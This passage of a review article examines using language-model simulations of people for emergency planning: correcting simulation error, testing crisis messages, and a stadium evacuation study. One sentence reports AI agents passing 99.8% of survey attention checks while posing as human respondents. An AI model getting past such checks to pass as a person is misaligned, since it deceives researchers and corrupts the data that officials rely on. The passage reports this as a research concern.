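At the start of a novel crisis, there are no human data on it (n is zero), so the formula cannot correct the simulation. Data on ordinary life, such as the diaries used to build the Philadelphia heatwave agents, do not record how people react to the danger. Data from 100 Georgia households improved the hurricane predictions, but those households had already decided whether to leave.

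Correcting a simulation by the error measured in an earlier event can make its prediction worse. Suppose a simulation overstated evacuation by 23 points in a hurricane and now predicts that 60% of residents will leave after a chemical leak, when 70% actually will. Subtracting 23 points lowers the prediction to 37% and increases the error from 10 points to 33. Wei and Zhu warn that their method does not justify extending a result to a different population, and a new hazard raises the same problem.

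Corrections estimated from some events sometimes work well for similar ones. Shao and colleagues rescaled GPT-4's prediction for each survey experiment using only the other experiments, which raised its skill score relative to a forecast of no effect from 0.10 to 0.66. But when they had Claude Sonnet 5.5 take part in simulated versions of two experiments about public opinion on climate change, the treatment shifted its answers about what others think by 0.065 standard deviations, compared with 0.351 for people. GPT-4's predictions needed shrinking, but shrinking this estimate would have made it less accurate. A correction may therefore fail when applied to a new model as well as to a new event.

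The most direct way to correct a simulation is to survey people rapidly. Silver's team did this just before Hurricane Irma, so it is possible when forecasters see the danger coming, but a chemical leak would give no such warning. Wang and colleagues note that after a disaster, the worst-affected people are the most likely to be missing from the sample because they are displaced, distressed or cut off. Calibrating the simulation to that sample would bias it toward the people who were easiest to reach.

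A newer problem with online surveys is that language models may supply some of the "human" answers, which would make the simulation's error look smaller than it is. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Westwood in which AI agents passed 99.8% of standard attention checks.

Ranges are safer than single numbers, but only if they account for the relevant sources of error. A 95% interval around the 47% estimate, at a correlation of 0.2 and full weight, would run from about 38% to 56%. That interval covers sampling error in the survey but not the possibility that people will act differently from how they answered. For an unfamiliar hazard, a planner could reasonably apply the errors from several past events to the new simulation and prepare for the whole range of results, though the next event may still fall outside it.

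Disagreement among models is a useful warning, but agreement is weak evidence because the models learned from much of the same text. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared 37 models as survey respondents. The best scored 0.81 for realism, about the same as a statistical model fitted to other people (0.82), while the same people's real answers scored 0.89. Adding human forecasters may help more than adding models, since GPT-4 and people together predicted the results of survey experiments better than either alone. Emergency staff would bring local knowledge, although some officials overestimate panic.

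### Testing crisis messages on simulated people

Message testing is among the most appealing uses of simulated subjects, because a planner mainly needs to know which draft works best. *PHORECAST* (2025), which presents a dataset of real people's reactions to health campaigns, argues that focus groups and randomized trials are often too slow for an emergency.

*Digital Twin Simulations of Theory-Driven Crisis Messaging During Hurricane Evacuations* (Walling, Desens and colleagues, 2026) tested six kinds of message on a simulated population of Miami-Dade County. Some messages stressed the danger, some that evacuating works and is feasible, and some what other people were doing or expected. Messages that combined the danger with a workable response persuaded the most simulated residents to leave. Adding information about other people had no clear benefit.

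That ranking matches the theory behind the messages. The theory was probably in the language models' training data, so the agents may have just reproduced it. The weak effect of social cues also fits poorly with Huang's review, in which seeing neighbors leave was among the best predictors of evacuation, though reading about neighbors leaving is different from seeing it.

*Simulating Crisis Cognition* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested hurricane messages on 1,813 agents. Agents received factual instructions alone, reassurance and facts together, or reassurance followed by facts.

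| Message | Action score, GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Reassurance and facts together | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Reassurance, then facts | 4.47 | 4.83 | 5.74 |

The action score behind this seemingly enormous gap counts verbs such as "evacuate" and "seal" in an agent's reply, so it measures talk about action. The two-step message also involved more processing by the model. The effect on emotion varied by model too. Compared with facts alone, the two-step message lowered anxiety a great deal in GPT-4o and Llama but only slightly in DeepSeek. Yuan and colleagues fairly describe their results as hypotheses for human trials.

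Tests against real readers have given mixed results. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) summarizes several headline studies, including one in which uncorrected model outputs recovered 39% of the effect that headlines had on readers of the website Upworthy. In another, a panel of ten personas ranked headlines worse than a single prompt about a generic reader. Elaborate personas may add nothing to a message test, so a planner should try the generic-reader prompt as a baseline.

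Advice may help real people less than it helps simulated people. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* compared how well real people and simulated patients chose the right level of care when they consulted the same chatbots about medical scenarios. The simulated patients did better on average, and a 10-point increase in their success rate corresponded to an increase of only 2 to 3 points for real people. An emergency hotline tested on simulated callers could seem much easier to use than it is.

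In the Baltimore survey, Bafna and colleagues could rank new questions much better than they could predict the answers. This supports using simulation only to screen drafts before testing them on residents. Screening will still eliminate some drafts that residents would have preferred.

### A stadium evacuation designed with planners

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, a design study by Li and colleagues, gives the fullest account of planners using such a simulation. The researchers worked with a university emergency team from May 2024 to August 2025, mainly with five of its members, and built five versions of the simulation.

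In the first simulation, 100 students spread an online lockdown announcement. The officials doubted its value because much of the talk in a real emergency happens in private channels, so nobody could check the simulation. The team switched to graduation, which happens publicly every year. The officials immediately noticed that a version with 500 agents lacked aisles, wheelchair routes and volunteer coordinators. The next version had 3,000 agents and included a severe-weather announcement. The officials used recordings of it to train coordinators before the May 2025 ceremony.

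When the researchers watched that ceremony, they found that their simulation had left out families and friends, who made up more than half the crowd. The worst congestion formed where students went to find them. The researchers rebuilt the system with nearly 13,000 agents, including families, and used GPT-4.1 to generate the agents' decisions and messages.

The officials then used the simulation to compare plans. Opening an unused northwest exit cut by 23% the time it took for 80% of the agents to leave, while moving the coordinators made little difference. The university began a feasibility review of the exit. The team also adopted training for coordinators on handling threats in one part of the stadium, and separate procedures for different emergencies.

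Nobody checked the emergency predictions against an emergency. The officials judged that the simulation matched a routine exit, including its length of about 20 minutes, but the researchers had rebuilt the simulation after watching that same event. One official said the match "gives us some baseline trust", and the team went on to simulate bomb threats. A calm exit can confirm the layout and walking speeds, but it provides no evidence about what people do when they are afraid. Even routine exits are hard to simulate accurately. Zhao, Li and Shirado later found that their simulated graduation crowd left faster than the filmed one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the changes improved safety. The university could test part of the exit result by opening the northwest gate at an ordinary graduation and timing the crowd.

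### Finding scenarios and forecasting numbers

The stadium team used its simulation both to notice things it had overlooked and to estimate how much an exit would help. These two uses require very different evidence.

An overlooked scenario only has to be possible to be worth discussing. If a simulation shows families blocking a walkway, planners can judge from experience whether that is realistic, and a false alarm takes a few minutes to dismiss. The stadium simulation was useful even when it was wrong, because its mistakes prompted officials to mention wheelchair users and family meeting points that had not come up in interviews. However, the officials supplied those insights, and the study had no comparison group, so a rough sketch of the stadium might have prompted the same remarks.

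Exploring with simulations can also mislead. Hullman and colleagues report that in one large replication, models produced statistically significant effects for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people, so many leads will be false. They also cite Messeri and Crockett's warning about an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which researchers believe they have explored every possibility but have explored only those the model tends to produce. Simulated people also cluster around typical profiles, so a simulation in which no one gets stranded is no reason to stop looking for real people who might be.

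The argument for using simulations to forecast numbers is that planners need numbers anyway. Someone has to decide how many buses to order, and without a simulation that figure comes from last year's plan or a guess. Calibrating the simulation against a fresh human sample can produce a sound estimate, even if most of the information comes from the sample. Without such a sample, the simulated number has an unknown error, and because it looks precise, officials may drop a safety margin they would have kept with a guess. For a new hazard, a planner could reasonably use the simulation to list what might go wrong and then size the bus fleet for a wide range of turnouts.

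The two uses are hard to keep apart. The northwest exit began as an idea to explore, but the 23% became an argument for changing a building. Hullman and colleagues suggest that research groups publish how they used simulations to choose what to study, together with the human results, so that others can learn how often those results confirm the leads. Emergency offices could do the same with drills by recording the simulation's prediction before each one and comparing it with what the coordinators and the crowd do.
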